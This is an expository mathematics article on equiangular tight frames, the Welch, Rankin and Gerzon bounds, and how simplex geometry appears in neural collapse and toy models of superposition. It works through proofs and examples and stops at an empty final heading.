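# Equiangular tight frames, the Welch bound and the simplex geometry of neural collapse

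## What are feature directions, class means and frames?

An equiangular tight frame is a set of unit vectors that covers every direction of a space evenly, and in which every two vectors overlap by the same amount. When there are more vectors than dimensions, as there usually are, some overlap is unavoidable, and an equiangular tight frame makes the largest overlap as small as possible. Engineers and mathematicians studied these sets long before anyone looked for them in neural networks. *Game of Sloanes* (Jasper, King and Mixon, 2019) lists applications in compressed sensing and quantum state tomography. It also mentions that the mathematician Neil Sloane took up a version of the problem of minimizing overlap after an oncologist asked a newsgroup in 1992 how best to separate laser beams going through a tumour.

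Two findings brought this geometry into machine learning. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained image classifiers for a long time and found that the average activations of the classes end up at the corners of a regular simplex, which generalizes the equilateral triangle and regular tetrahedron to higher dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to store more properties of an input than they had dimensions. The directions representing these properties formed triangles, tetrahedra and other shapes. The simplex is the simplest equiangular tight frame with more vectors than dimensions.

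### Activations and feature directions

Each layer of a neural network turns an input into a list of d numbers, the activations. The list is a vector, an arrow from the origin to a point in a space of d dimensions. A feature is a property of the input. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, define it as any function that assigns a number to each text, such as whether the text is a question or whether it is about dogs, so a feature exists independently of any network. A feature direction is the vector that stands for the feature in the activations. If n features have directions w_1, …, w_n and occur in amounts x_1, …, x_n, then a linear representation of them is the weighted sum

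h = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + … + x_n w_n,

or h = Wx for short, where W is the matrix with the feature directions as its columns.

Networks seem to represent some features as directions. The best-known example is arithmetic on word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". In Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, researchers found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, and strengthening it steered the model's output towards the bridge. But *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) also collects counterexamples. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction captures. Word arithmetic is also unreliable. One set of word vectors scored 75% on one collection of analogies and below 30% on a larger one. The evidence supports little more than the claim that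 some features are directions, and the mathematics below applies to those features.

### Overlap and the limit of d orthogonal directions

The inner product ⟨u, v⟩ of two vectors is the sum of the products of their corresponding coordinates. Dividing it by the lengths of both vectors gives the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for orthogonal (perpendicular) vectors and −1 for opposite ones. For unit vectors, which have length 1, the inner product equals the cosine.

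Suppose all feature directions are unit vectors, and take the inner product of the activations with w_i in order to read feature i back:

⟨w_i, h⟩ = x_i + the sum, over all other features j, of x_j ⟨w_i, w_j⟩.

The first term is the correct reading, and the rest is interference, a false signal from other active features. Garg and colleagues call interference positive when the inner product is above zero, so that feature j raises the reading of feature i, and negative when feature j lowers it.

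This is a tied readout, meaning that the same vector encodes the feature and reads it. A network doesn't have to use one. Garg and colleagues give each feature a representation vector and a separate probe vector, and note that a probe only has to be nearly orthogonal to the *other* features' representation vectors. They construct cases where the representation vectors overlap heavily and linear probes still recover every feature well. So how far apart feature directions must be depends on the readout, and most of the geometry here assumes a tied one.

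The Gram matrix W^T W is the n-by-n matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the inner product ⟨w_i, w_j⟩. For unit vectors, the diagonal entries are all 1. A tied readout has no interference only if every other entry is 0, in which case the Gram matrix is the identity.

That is possible only when n is at most d. Suppose that n nonzero vectors are mutually orthogonal and that some combination c_1 w_1 + … + c_n w_n equals zero. Taking the inner product of this sum with any w_i leaves only c_i times the squared length of w_i, so every c_i must be zero. The vectors are therefore linearly independent, and a d-dimensional space contains at most d linearly independent vectors. The same limit follows from the Gram matrix, whose rank (the number of linearly independent columns) is at most d, while the n-by-n identity has rank n.

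Storing more than d features thus means accepting overlap. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition.

### The toy model of superposition

Elhage and colleagues built the smallest network they could think of in which superposition might appear. Its input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. When that probability is high the input is sparse, meaning that only a few features, k of them, are active at once. The network compresses x into d dimensions and tries to rebuild it:

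h = Wx, followed by x' = ReLU(W^T h + b) = ReLU(W^T W x + b).

Here b, the bias, is a list of n numbers, and ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Training adjusts W and b to make the squared difference between x and x' small, with each feature weighted by its importance.

The encoder affects the output only through the Gram matrix W^T W, so rotating all the feature directions together does not change the output. Apart from the bias, training determines only the inner products in this matrix, whose rank cannot exceed d. Any regular shape emerges because its overlaps increase the loss least.

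The smallest case has two features and one dimension, with W = [1, −1], so the features point in opposite directions. The Gram matrix has ones on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere. With no bias, it maps the input (1, 0) to (1, −1), and ReLU then recovers (1, 0) by setting the negative entry to zero. The input (0, 1) is recovered in the same way. The input (1, 1) gives (0, 0) because the two features cancel. Two features can therefore share one dimension as long as they rarely occur together.

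Without the ReLU, the negative number would stay in the output as an error, and Elhage and colleagues note that a purely linear model never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions. When most features were active most of the time, their ReLU model also stored only the d most important features and dropped the others. As the inputs became sparser, it began to store extra features, at first as opposite pairs like the one above.

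### The last layer of a classifier

A network that sorts images into n classes ends in a linear step. The earlier layers turn an image into last-layer activations h, a vector in d dimensions. Each class c has a weight vector w_c and a bias b_c. The network computes the score ⟨w_c, h⟩ + b_c for every class and outputs the class with the highest score as the label.

The class mean is the average of h over the training images of one class. Papyan and colleagues subtract the average over all training images from it, and all class means below are centred this way. If every class has the same number of images, the n centred means sum to zero. They are therefore linearly dependent and cannot be mutually orthogonal, however many dimensions the layer has.

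If n vectors sum to zero and have equal lengths and equal pairwise angles, then n determines the angle. With the vectors scaled to unit length, let s be the cosine between each pair. The inner product of any one vector with the sum of all n is 1 + (n−1)s. Since the sum is zero, s must be −1/(n−1). These n unit vectors form the simplex, which spans n−1 dimensions. For three classes, the cosine is −1/2, an angle of 120 degrees. For a thousand, it is about −0.001, an angle just over 90 degrees.

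Papyan and colleagues observed that late in training, the activations of each class shrink onto their class mean, and the class means and the weight vectors converge, up to scale, to the same simplex. They called this neural collapse. The readout ends up tied even though the network's design doesn't require it.

### Frames, and three vectors in the plane

A frame in a finite-dimensional space is a set of vectors that spans the space. It can have more vectors than a basis, and frame theory is mostly about how to use the extra vectors.

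A frame is tight if it covers every direction equally. This means that WW^T = A·I, where I is the d-by-d identity and A is a positive number. WW^T is a d-by-d matrix, unlike the Gram matrix W^T W, which is n-by-n for n frame vectors. Equivalently, for every unit vector u, the squared inner products of u with the frame vectors sum to A. If the n frame vectors have unit length, A = n/d.

The coherence of a set of unit vectors is the largest absolute inner product between any two of them. An equiangular tight frame (ETF) is a tight frame of unit vectors in which every pair has the same absolute inner product. The Welch bound is a lower bound on the coherence of n unit vectors in d dimensions, where n > d, and a set reaches it exactly when it is an ETF. ETFs don't exist for every n and d, and where none exists, the lowest achievable coherence is above the bound.

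Three unit vectors at 120 degrees in the plane make the standard example, which frame theorists call the Mercedes-Benz frame after the car badge:

w_1 = (1, 0), w_2 = (−1/2, √3/2), w_3 = (−1/2, −√3/2).

Their Gram matrix is

| | w_1 | w_2 | w_3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| w_1 | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| w_2 | −1/2 | 1 | −1/2 |
| w_3 | −1/2 | −1/2 | 1 |

All the off-diagonal entries have absolute value 1/2, so the set is equiangular with coherence 1/2. Computing WW^T shows that it is also tight. The top-left entry is the sum of the squared first coordinates, 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/2. The bottom-right entry is the sum of the squared second coordinates, 0 + 3/4 + 3/4 = 3/2. The other two entries are both 0 − √3/4 + √3/4 = 0. So WW^T = (3/2)I, with A = n/d = 3/2. The squares of all nine entries of the Gram matrix add up to the frame potential, 3 + 6/4 = 4.5, which measures total overlap rather than worst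 overlap.

Neither equiangularity nor tightness implies the other. The four vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) form a tight frame with A = 2, but they are not equiangular because the absolute overlap is 0 for some pairs and 1 for others. Two unit vectors at 60 degrees are equiangular, since there is only one pair, but they are not tight. Their squared overlaps sum to 3/2 with the unit vector midway between them and to 1/2 with the unit vector perpendicular to it.

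Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, use the triangle to store colours, with w_1 for red, w_2 for green and w_3 for blue. Storing three amounts in two dimensions loses information. A dark red with the amounts (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon with the amounts (1, 2/3, 2/3) both map to the point (1/3, 0), because the three vectors sum to zero and adding the same amount of each changes nothing. If at most two of red, green and blue may be present at once, each point in the plane again corresponds to a single colour, but salmon and white can no longer be represented.

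Even then the ReLU readout is imperfect. With no bias, it recovers red alone exactly. It returns red and green at full strength, (1, 1, 0), as (1/2, 1/2, 0), which has the right features at half their amounts. It returns full red with a little green, (1, 0.4, 0), as (0.8, 0, 0), which omits the green. Support recovery means correctly identifying which features are active, whatever their amounts. Ivanitskiy and colleagues use it as their criterion for successful superposition, and they restrict each feature to 0 or 1 so that faint features don't cause it to fail.

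Tight frames arise in the toy model beyond this one example. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) derives that if the features use up all the available capacity, they must separate into groups in different subspaces, and each group forms a tight frame.

### Signed and absolute overlap

The signed overlap of two vectors is their cosine, and their absolute overlap is the absolute value of that cosine. Opposite vectors have a cosine of −1, so they have the smallest possible signed overlap but the largest possible absolute overlap. W = [1, −1] stores two features in opposite directions. This is a good solution in the toy model, even though its coherence is as bad as if both features were stored along the same vector.

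Coherence ignores the sign because, as Jasper and colleagues explain, it measures how well *lines* through the origin are spread, and w and −w lie on the same line. Spreading *points* on a sphere is a different problem, where the goal is to minimize the largest signed overlap.

The triangle is both an ETF and a simplex, which makes the difference between the two easy to miss. Replacing w_2 with −w_2 leaves the three lines unchanged, so WW^T is still (3/2)I, the coherence is still 1/2, and the set is still an ETF. But the new w_2 has a cosine of +1/2 with each of the other two vectors, so the set is no longer a simplex. In the toy model without a bias, the input (1, 0, 0) would now give the output (1, 1/2, 0), because ReLU doesn't remove the false positive value of 1/2. A negative bias could remove it, but would also shrink the correct value. A network with a ReLU at the end therefore does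 better with the simplex, even though the two sets are equally good by the standards of frame theory.

Both settings produce simplexes, but this may not mean that the simplex is the best way to arrange representations and that training finds it wherever it can. Elhage and colleagues thought it likely that their neat shapes were partly peculiar to the toy model. Ivanitskiy and colleagues, who discuss both phenomena, "view the neural collapse phenomenon as distinct from superposition". A simplex also holds only one more vector than its space has dimensions, while the point of superposition is to store far more features than that.

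## How close to orthogonal can n vectors in d dimensions be?

If n exceeds d, n unit vectors in d dimensions cannot all be orthogonal. The lower bound on their overlap depends on whether we measure the total overlap or only that of the worst pair, and on whether we count negative overlaps. Each bound has a short proof.

### The Welch bound

The Gram matrix of n unit vectors w_1, …, w_n in d dimensions, with n > d, is G = W^T W, where W is the matrix whose columns are the vectors. G is symmetric, so it has n real eigenvalues (numbers λ with Gv = λv for some nonzero vector v). None of them is negative, because c^T G c is the squared length of the vector Wc for any list c of n real numbers.

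The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. Every diagonal entry of G is 1, so its eigenvalues add up to n. The rank of G is at most d, so at most d eigenvalues are nonzero. We call these λ_1, …, λ_d, adding zeros if there are fewer than d.

The frame potential is the sum of the squares of all n² entries of G. It equals the trace of G², which is the sum of the squared eigenvalues. So the question is how small a sum of d squares can be when the d numbers add up to n. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, applied to the lists (λ_1, …, λ_d) and (1, …, 1), gives

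n² = (λ_1 + … + λ_d)² ≤ d (λ_1² + … + λ_d²),

and therefore

frame potential ≥ n²/d.

The diagonal of G contributes n to the frame potential whatever the vectors are. Subtracting it leaves the overlaps between different vectors:

sum of ⟨w_i, w_j⟩² over all i ≠ j ≥ n²/d − n = n(n−d)/d.

This sum has n(n−1) terms, since it counts each pair twice. The largest term is at least as large as the average term, so the coherence μ satisfies

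μ ≥ √( (n−d) / (d(n−1)) ).

This is the Welch bound, which the engineer Lloyd Welch published in 1974 with communications in mind. A receiver that uses inner products to pick out one signal from a mixture also picks up the others, in proportion to their overlap with the wanted one. Welch and Scholtz (1976), in *Research in Communication Theory*, describe the bound as a "relatively tight lower bound on the maximum cross correlation of a signal set". Welch's proof was analytical. The eigenvalue argument came later, and Datta, Howard and Cochran (2009), in *Geometry of the Welch Bounds*, trace it to at least 1998.

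The argument uses two inequalities. The first, Cauchy–Schwarz, is an equality only if λ_1, …, λ_d all equal n/d. Since the d-by-d matrix WW^T has the same nonzero eigenvalues as G, WW^T is then (n/d)I and the vectors form a tight frame. The second, that the largest squared overlap is at least the average, is an equality only if all absolute overlaps are equal. So the total squared overlap is minimal exactly for tight frames, and the coherence reaches the Welch bound exactly for ETFs.

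### Why tight frames are easy to find

Mixon, Needham and colleagues (2021), in *Three proofs of the Benedetto-Fickus theorem*, prove the bound on the total in one line. Take the difference between WW^T and (n/d)I, square all its entries and add them up. The result cannot be negative, and multiplying it out gives

0 ≤ ‖WW^T − (n/d)I‖² = frame potential − n²/d.

The excess of the frame potential over n²/d also measures how far a set is from being tight, since it equals the squared distance between WW^T and (n/d)I.

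Benedetto and Fickus (2003) named the frame potential in *Finite normalized tight frames*. They treated the vectors like charges on a sphere, which repel each other until they settle. Under the ordinary electrostatic force, charges can settle into stable arrangements that don't have the lowest possible energy, and the number of these arrangements seems to grow exponentially with the number of charges. But Benedetto and Fickus proved that every local minimum of the frame potential is a global one.

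Mixon and colleagues show that at any critical point of the frame potential, every vector is an eigenvector of WW^T. If the set isn't tight, WW^T has more than one distinct eigenvalue, and the vectors fall into groups that lie in mutually orthogonal subspaces. The subspace with the largest eigenvalue has the most vectors per dimension. Tilting some of them towards a less crowded subspace, by suitable amounts, lowers the potential.

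For example, three unit vectors in the plane, two at (1, 0) and one at (0, 1), have frame potential 3 + 2 = 5, while the minimum is n²/d = 4.5. No small move changes the potential to first order, so an optimizer that checks only the gradient might stop here. But the potential can still be lowered, because the horizontal axis has two vectors and the vertical axis has only one. If the two coinciding vectors rotate by an angle t in opposite directions, their squared overlap with each other falls from 1 to cos²(2t), and each gains a squared overlap of sin²(t) with the third vector. For small t the loss is about 4t² and the combined gain is about 2t², so the potential falls. It reaches 4.5 at t = 30 degrees, where the three lines are those of the Mercedes-Benz frame.

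Since a minimum always exists, the theorem also implies that there is a tight frame for every n ≥ d. ETFs are much rarer and exist only for some pairs (n, d).

Suppose that the readout is tied and the feature amounts are independent, with mean zero and the same variance σ². The expected squared interference in the reading of feature i is then σ² times the sum of its squared overlaps with the other features. Summed over all features, the expected squared error is σ² times the total squared overlap. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that this error is at least σ² n(n−d)/d, and that every tight frame attains this bound.

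With n = 2d, this error is σ² per feature, which is no better than guessing zero every time. Superposition therefore looks like a bad idea with a linear tied readout of this kind, however well one arranges the vectors. Separate reading vectors or a ReLU can reduce the error, so the formula doesn't predict the loss of the toy model.

### The size of the bound

| n | d | Welch bound | Angle between lines |
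| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2 | 1/2 | 60° |
| 6 | 3 | 1/√5 ≈ 0.447 | 63.4° |
| 28 | 7 | 1/3 | 70.5° |
| 101 | 100 | 0.010 | 89.4° |
| 200 | 100 | 0.071 | 85.9° |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.095 | 84.6° |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.100 | 84.3° |

Sets that reach the bound exist in the first four cases. The triangle reaches it for 3 vectors in 2 dimensions, and the simplex reaches it for 101 in 100. For 6 vectors in 3 dimensions, the set has one unit vector along each line joining opposite corners of an icosahedron.

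The squared bound is 1/d times (n−d)/(n−1), and the second factor approaches 1 as n grows. So the bound never exceeds 1/√d, and it is close to that value when n is much larger than d. In 100 dimensions, it barely changes between a thousand vectors and a million.

If d stays fixed and n keeps growing, the vectors crowd together and the smallest achievable coherence approaches 1. The Welch bound doesn't reflect this because it uses only the average squared overlap, which a few very close pairs barely affect. For a million vectors in 100 dimensions, the bound is about 0.1, but the largest overlap must be greater than that.

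Welch's paper has a whole family of bounds that partly repair this. Raise every entry of the Gram matrix to the power r. The new matrix still has ones on the diagonal and no negative eigenvalues, but its rank can now be as large as B, the binomial coefficient "d+r−1 choose r". The same argument then gives

μ^(2r) ≥ (n/B − 1) / (n−1).

Setting r = 1 gives the bound above. Higher powers give more weight to the largest overlaps, but the bound is trivial unless n exceeds B. For a million vectors in 100 dimensions, the lower bound on the largest overlap is 0.118 with r = 2 and 0.130 with r = 3. With r = 4, B is about 4.4 million, so the bound is trivial.

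Other bounds are stronger when n is only slightly above d. *A Delsarte-Style Proof of the Bukh-Cox Bound* (Magsino, Mixon and Parshall, 2019) compares several of them with the best known sets of vectors in six dimensions. For 8 and 9 vectors in six dimensions, the strongest is a 2018 bound by Boris Bukh and Christopher Cox.

### The regular pentagon

Minimizing the total overlap doesn't minimize the worst overlap. The regular pentagon, five unit vectors in the plane spaced 72 degrees apart, is a good example because Elhage and colleagues found pentagons in their toy models.

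In a regular pentagon of unit vectors, each vector has two neighbours at 72 degrees, with a cosine of 0.309, and two vectors at 144 degrees, with a cosine of −0.809. The squares of these cosines are 0.095 and 0.655, which sum to 0.75. Each vector therefore contributes 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 to the total of squared cosines, and all five contribute 7.5. The minimum is n(n−d)/d = 5 × 3/2 = 7.5, so the pentagon is a tight frame and no set of five unit vectors in the plane has a smaller total.

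The Welch bound for five vectors in two dimensions is √(3/8) ≈ 0.612. The pentagon's overlaps have this root mean square, as those of any tight frame do. But they are not all equal, so the pentagon's coherence is higher, at 0.809.

No other five vectors in the plane can do better than the pentagon. Five lines through the origin divide 180 degrees into five gaps. The smallest gap is at most 36 degrees, so some pair has an absolute overlap of at least cos 36° = 0.809. The pentagon's neighboring lines are exactly 36 degrees apart, so they reach this limit. In general, the best n lines in the plane are equally spaced, a result that *Universal optimal configurations for the p-frame potentials* (Chen, Gonzales and colleagues, 2019) cites from earlier work. The paper also gives a sharper version of the higher-order bounds for real vectors. With fourth powers, this version raises the lower limit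 for five vectors in the plane from 0.612 to 0.684, still well below 0.809.

A tight frame of five vectors in the plane can have higher coherence than the pentagon. One example adds (1, 0) and (0, 1) to the three vectors of the Mercedes-Benz frame. WW^T is (3/2)I for the three vectors and I for the added pair, so it is (5/2)I for the whole set, which is therefore tight and has the same total of 7.5. But the set contains (1, 0) twice, so its coherence is 1. If these were feature directions, two of the features would be indistinguishable, even though the frame potential is the same as the pentagon's.

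### Rankin's bounds on signed overlap

The bounds so far ignore the sign of the cosine between two vectors. When the sign counts, the task is to make the largest cosine as small as possible. *The closest packing of spherical caps in n dimensions* (Rankin, 1955) treats this as a packing problem. Two circular caps on a sphere, each of angular radius α, don't overlap if their centres are at least 2α apart, so fitting n equal caps that are as large as possible means spreading n points as widely as possible.

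Rankin's simplex bound puts the largest cosine at −1/(n−1) or above. The squared length of the sum of all the vectors cannot be negative, so

0 ≤ |w_1 + … + w_n|² = n + (sum of ⟨w_i, w_j⟩ over all i ≠ j) ≤ n + n(n−1)s,

where s is the largest cosine. Solving for s gives s ≥ −1/(n−1).

The bound holds with equality only when the vectors sum to zero and all the cosines are the same. Those two conditions define the simplex, so the bound can be reached only for n ≤ d+1. Cohn (2016), in *Packing, coding, and ground states*, notes that for these n the simplex is the only optimal arrangement, apart from rotations and reflections. Lu and Steinerberger (2020), in *Neural collapse with cross-entropy loss*, use the same inequality to prove that a classification loss is lowest at a simplex.

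The proofs of the simplex bound and the Welch bound both start from a square that can't be negative and then compare a maximum with an average. The simplex bound uses the sum of the vectors, while the Welch bound uses WW^T, the sum of the matrices w_i w_i^T, each of which stays the same when w_i changes sign.

When n is at least d+2, Rankin's orthoplex bound gives the stronger result that the largest cosine is at least 0. In other words, at most d+1 vectors can all be at obtuse angles to one another. The proof below adapts one from *A brief introduction to equi-chordal and equi-isoclinic tight fusion frames* (Fickus, Jasper and colleagues, 2017).

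Look for numbers c_1, …, c_n, not all zero, such that c_1 w_1 + … + c_n w_n = 0 and c_1 + … + c_n = 0. That makes d+1 linear equations (d for the coordinates and one for the sum) in at least d+2 unknowns, so a solution exists. Since the numbers sum to zero, some are positive and some are negative. Move the negative ones to the other side:

v = (sum of c_i w_i over the positive c_i) = (sum of |c_j| w_j over the negative c_j).

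The squared length of v is the inner product of these two expressions. This is a sum of terms c_i |c_j| ⟨w_i, w_j⟩, where i and j are different and the coefficients c_i |c_j| are positive. If every cosine were negative, the squared length would be negative, which is impossible. So at least one cosine is zero or positive.

The square in the plane attains this bound with n = 4. Neighbouring corners are at right angles and opposite corners have a cosine of −1, so the largest cosine is 0. In three dimensions, the octahedron attains it with n = 6. In d dimensions, the orthoplex, which consists of d orthogonal unit vectors and their opposites, attains it with n = 2d. The best possible largest cosine therefore rises from −1/d to 0 when n goes from d+1 to d+2, and stays at 0 up to n = 2d.

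Cox, King and colleagues (2020), in *Uniquely optimal codes of low complexity are symmetric*, worked out all the sets that attain 0. The vectors split into groups that lie in mutually orthogonal subspaces, and each group has one more vector than its subspace has dimensions. Any remaining vectors are linearly independent and orthogonal to all the groups. A set of n vectors needs at least n−d such groups, and each takes up at least one dimension, so n cannot exceed 2d.

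Unlike the simplex, these sets are often not unique. For example, five vectors in three dimensions can have two at the poles and the other three anywhere on the equator, as long as no two of those three are less than 90 degrees apart.

### When the signed and absolute bounds agree

For n = d+1, the Welch bound is √(1/(d·d)) = 1/d. The cosine between any two of the d+1 vectors in a regular simplex is −1/d, so the simplex reaches both the Welch bound and Rankin's simplex bound.

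The simplex is also the only set of n = d+1 vectors that reaches the Welch bound, up to sign changes. The Gram matrix of an ETF with n = d+1 has d eigenvalues equal to n/d and one equal to zero, so it equals (n/d)(I − uu^T) for some unit vector u. The diagonal entries are 1, so every coordinate of u must be 1/√n or −1/√n. Replacing w_i with −w_i wherever the coordinate is negative makes every off-diagonal entry −1/d, so the resulting vectors form a simplex.

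No set of more than d+1 vectors can reach both the Welch bound and the orthoplex bound. A set that reaches the Welch bound is an ETF, so its cosines all have the same nonzero absolute value μ. By the orthoplex bound, at least one cosine is nonnegative, so it must equal +μ, which is greater than the orthoplex bound of 0. Changing the signs of some vectors doesn't help, because the new set is still an ETF.

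The best figures for small n and d are as follows.

| n | d | Smallest largest cosine | Figure | Smallest coherence | Figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2 | −1/2 | triangle | 1/2 | triangle |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | square | 0.707 | four lines 45° apart |
| 5 | 2 | 0.309 | pentagon | 0.809 | pentagon |
| 4 | 3 | −1/3 | tetrahedron | 1/3 | tetrahedron |
| 6 | 3 | 0 | octahedron | 0.447 | icosahedron diagonals |

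The square and the octahedron are optimal for signed overlap, but they have the worst possible coherence because they contain opposite vectors. The pentagon is optimal for both, even though it reaches neither the Welch bound nor the orthoplex bound.

The Welch bound is in fact a disguised version of Rankin's simplex bound. Fickus and colleagues give the translation. Replace each unit vector w with the matrix ww^T − I/d, which is the same for w and −w and so represents a line. Treat these matrices as vectors, taking inner products entry by entry. The cosine between the matrices for w_i and w_j is then

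(d⟨w_i, w_j⟩² − 1) / (d − 1).

The largest of these cosines is at least −1/(n−1) by the simplex bound, so the largest squared overlap is at least (n−d)/(d(n−1)), the square of the Welch bound. An ETF is therefore a set of lines whose matrices form a simplex.

In the plane the translation doubles angles, since 2cos²θ − 1 = cos 2θ. Five lines become five points on a circle, and the pentagon falls short of the Welch bound because a simplex with five points needs four dimensions. In d dimensions the matrices occupy a space of d(d+1)/2 − 1 dimensions. A simplex can have at most one more point than the dimension of its space, so an ETF of real vectors can have at most d(d+1)/2 members.

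More vectors also fit if negative overlaps of any size are allowed. If n vectors have coherence μ, adding their opposites gives 2n vectors whose largest cosine is still μ. For example, the 28 vectors in seven dimensions with coherence 1/3 become 56 vectors with largest cosine 1/3. Cohn lists this set of 56 among the few that minimize energy for a very broad class of repulsive forces.

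## How many vectors can reach the Welch bound, and how many fit if more overlap is allowed?

Only an ETF reaches the Welch bound. A real ETF in d dimensions has at most d(d+1)/2 vectors, and for most sizes below that limit none exists. If overlaps up to any fixed positive tolerance are allowed, the number of vectors that fit grows exponentially with d.

### Gerzon's bound

The limit of d(d+1)/2 applies to every set of equiangular lines, tight or not. The usual proof is due to Michael Gerzon. Suppose that n unit vectors all have the same absolute overlap μ < 1. The proof replaces each vector w_i with the matrix P_i = w_i w_i^T, which projects onto the line through w_i. The entry-by-entry inner product of P_i and P_j is ⟨w_i, w_j⟩², which is 1 if i = j and μ² otherwise.

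These matrices are linearly independent. If c_1 P_1 + … + c_n P_n = 0, then taking the inner product with P_i gives

(1 − μ²) c_i + μ² (c_1 + … + c_n) = 0.

The second term is the same for every i, so all the c_i equal a single number c. The equation becomes c(1 − μ² + nμ²) = 0, so c = 0. A symmetric d-by-d matrix has d(d+1)/2 free entries, those on and above the diagonal, so at most d(d+1)/2 such matrices can be linearly independent.

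For complex vectors, the P_i are Hermitian matrices. Each is determined by d real entries on the diagonal and d(d−1)/2 complex entries above it, or d² real numbers in all, so the limit is d².

A real set that reaches Gerzon's limit is an ETF with overlap 1/√(d+2). The only known examples are in dimensions d = 2, 3, 7 and 23, with 3, 6, 28 and 276 vectors. Mathematicians have ruled out the next two candidates, d = 47 and d = 79.

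### 28 vectors in seven dimensions

The vector (−3, −3, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) has 28 distinct rearrangements, one for each pair of positions that can hold the −3s. The entries of each sum to zero, so all 28 vectors are orthogonal to (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and lie in a seven-dimensional subspace. Each has squared length 9 + 9 + 6 = 24.

If two of these vectors have a −3 in the same position, their inner product is 9 − 3 − 3 + 5 = 8. If they don't, it is −12 + 4 = −8. Dividing by 24 gives overlaps of 1/3 and −1/3. The Welch bound for 28 vectors in seven dimensions is √(21/(7 × 27)) = 1/3, so these vectors form an ETF.

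Its pattern of signs turns the search for real ETFs into a problem about graphs. We pick one vector and flip the signs of the others where necessary, so that it has a positive overlap with all of them. We then draw a point for each of the other 27 vectors and join two points if their vectors have a negative overlap. Every point has ten neighbours. Two joined points share one neighbour, and two unjoined points share five. The 27 straight lines on a smooth cubic surface give the same graph if we join the lines that meet.

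A graph is strongly regular if every point has the same number of neighbours and the number of neighbours two points share depends only on whether they are joined. Every real ETF with n > d+1 gives a strongly regular graph on n−1 points. Conversely, a strongly regular graph with suitable neighbour counts gives an ETF.

### Why the inverse overlap is usually an odd integer

The Gram matrix of a real ETF has the form I + μS, where S has zeros on the diagonal and ±1 everywhere else. The eigenvalues of the Gram matrix are 0, with multiplicity n−d, and n/d, with multiplicity d. So the eigenvalues of S are −1/μ, with multiplicity n−d, and (n−d)/(dμ), with multiplicity d.

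S has integer entries, so if it has an irrational eigenvalue, that number's algebraic conjugates are also eigenvalues, with the same multiplicity. For example, √5 would come with −√5. When n ≠ 2d, the two eigenvalues of S have different multiplicities, so both must be rational. A rational eigenvalue of an integer matrix is an integer, so 1/μ is an integer.

The integer 1/μ is also odd if n > d+1. Let A be the matrix with a 1 wherever S has a −1, and zeros elsewhere. Then S = J − I − 2A, where J is the all-ones matrix. The eigenvalue −1/μ of S has multiplicity at least 2, so it has an eigenvector v whose entries sum to zero. Since Jv = 0, Av = ½(1/μ − 1)v. The number ½(1/μ − 1) is a rational eigenvalue of an integer matrix, so it is an integer and 1/μ is odd.

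If n = 2d, then 1/μ = √(2d−1), which need not be an integer. For the six diagonals of the icosahedron, it is √5. But x = ½(1/μ − 1) is an eigenvalue of A and satisfies x² + x = (d−1)/2. This requires (d−1)/2 to be an integer, so d must be odd.

Writing m for 1/μ and solving the Welch formula for n gives

n = d(m² − 1)/(m² − d).

For a given d, there are only a few odd values of m to try. Together with Gerzon's bound, this settles the small dimensions completely:

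| d | Real ETFs with more than d+1 vectors | Overlap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 6 | 1/√5 |
| 4 | none | |
| 5 | 10 | 1/3 |
| 6 | 16 | 1/3 |
| 7 | 14 | 1/√13 |
| 7 | 28 | 1/3 |
| 8 | none | |

In higher dimensions, some sizes pass these tests even though no ETF of that size exists. An ETF of 76 vectors in 19 dimensions would have overlap 1/5, but it would require a strongly regular graph on 75 points in which each point has 32 neighbours. Jernej Azarija and Tilen Marc proved in 2015 that there is no such graph.

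### Naimark complements

Every ETF of n vectors in d dimensions has a partner ETF of n vectors in n−d dimensions, which frame theorists call its Naimark complement. If the original unit vectors are the columns of a d-by-n matrix W, the rows of W are mutually orthogonal and equally long because the frame is tight. We can add n−d more rows of the same length, orthogonal to the first d and to each other. The columns of the matrix formed by these new rows, rescaled to unit length, are the vectors of the partner ETF.

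The columns of the full n-by-n matrix are also orthogonal, so the overlap between two columns in the first d rows and their overlap in the new rows must sum to zero. After rescaling, each inner product in the complement is the original one times −d/(n−d). The complement of an ETF is therefore another ETF, with the sign of every inner product reversed, as Ivanitskiy and colleagues note. The 28 vectors in seven dimensions give 28 vectors in 21 dimensions, with overlap 1/9.

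The complement of the simplex is n copies of the number 1 on a line. Their overlaps are all 1, and changing the sign and dividing by n − 1 gives −1/(n−1), the overlap between simplex vectors. A simplex therefore exists for every n, but other ETFs are harder to construct.

Gerzon's bound also applies to the complement of a real ETF, unless the ETF is a simplex, whose complement has μ = 1. Any other real ETF must therefore satisfy n ≤ c(c+1)/2, where c = n−d, so c must be at least roughly √(2d). In 100 dimensions, for example, a simplex has 101 vectors, but no real ETF has 102 to 114.

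Magsino and colleagues use complements to find a better lower bound on coherence for sizes in this gap. They show that the coherence of n vectors in d dimensions is at least n divided by the total absolute overlap between different vectors of a tight frame in n−d dimensions. That total is largest when the frame is equiangular, and this maximum gives the Welch bound. If n−d is too small for an equiangular frame, the total must be smaller, which raises the lower bound and gives the Bukh–Cox bound. For 102 vectors in 100 dimensions, the complex version of the Bukh–Cox bound is 0.0146, while the Welch bound is 0.0141.

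### Other constructions

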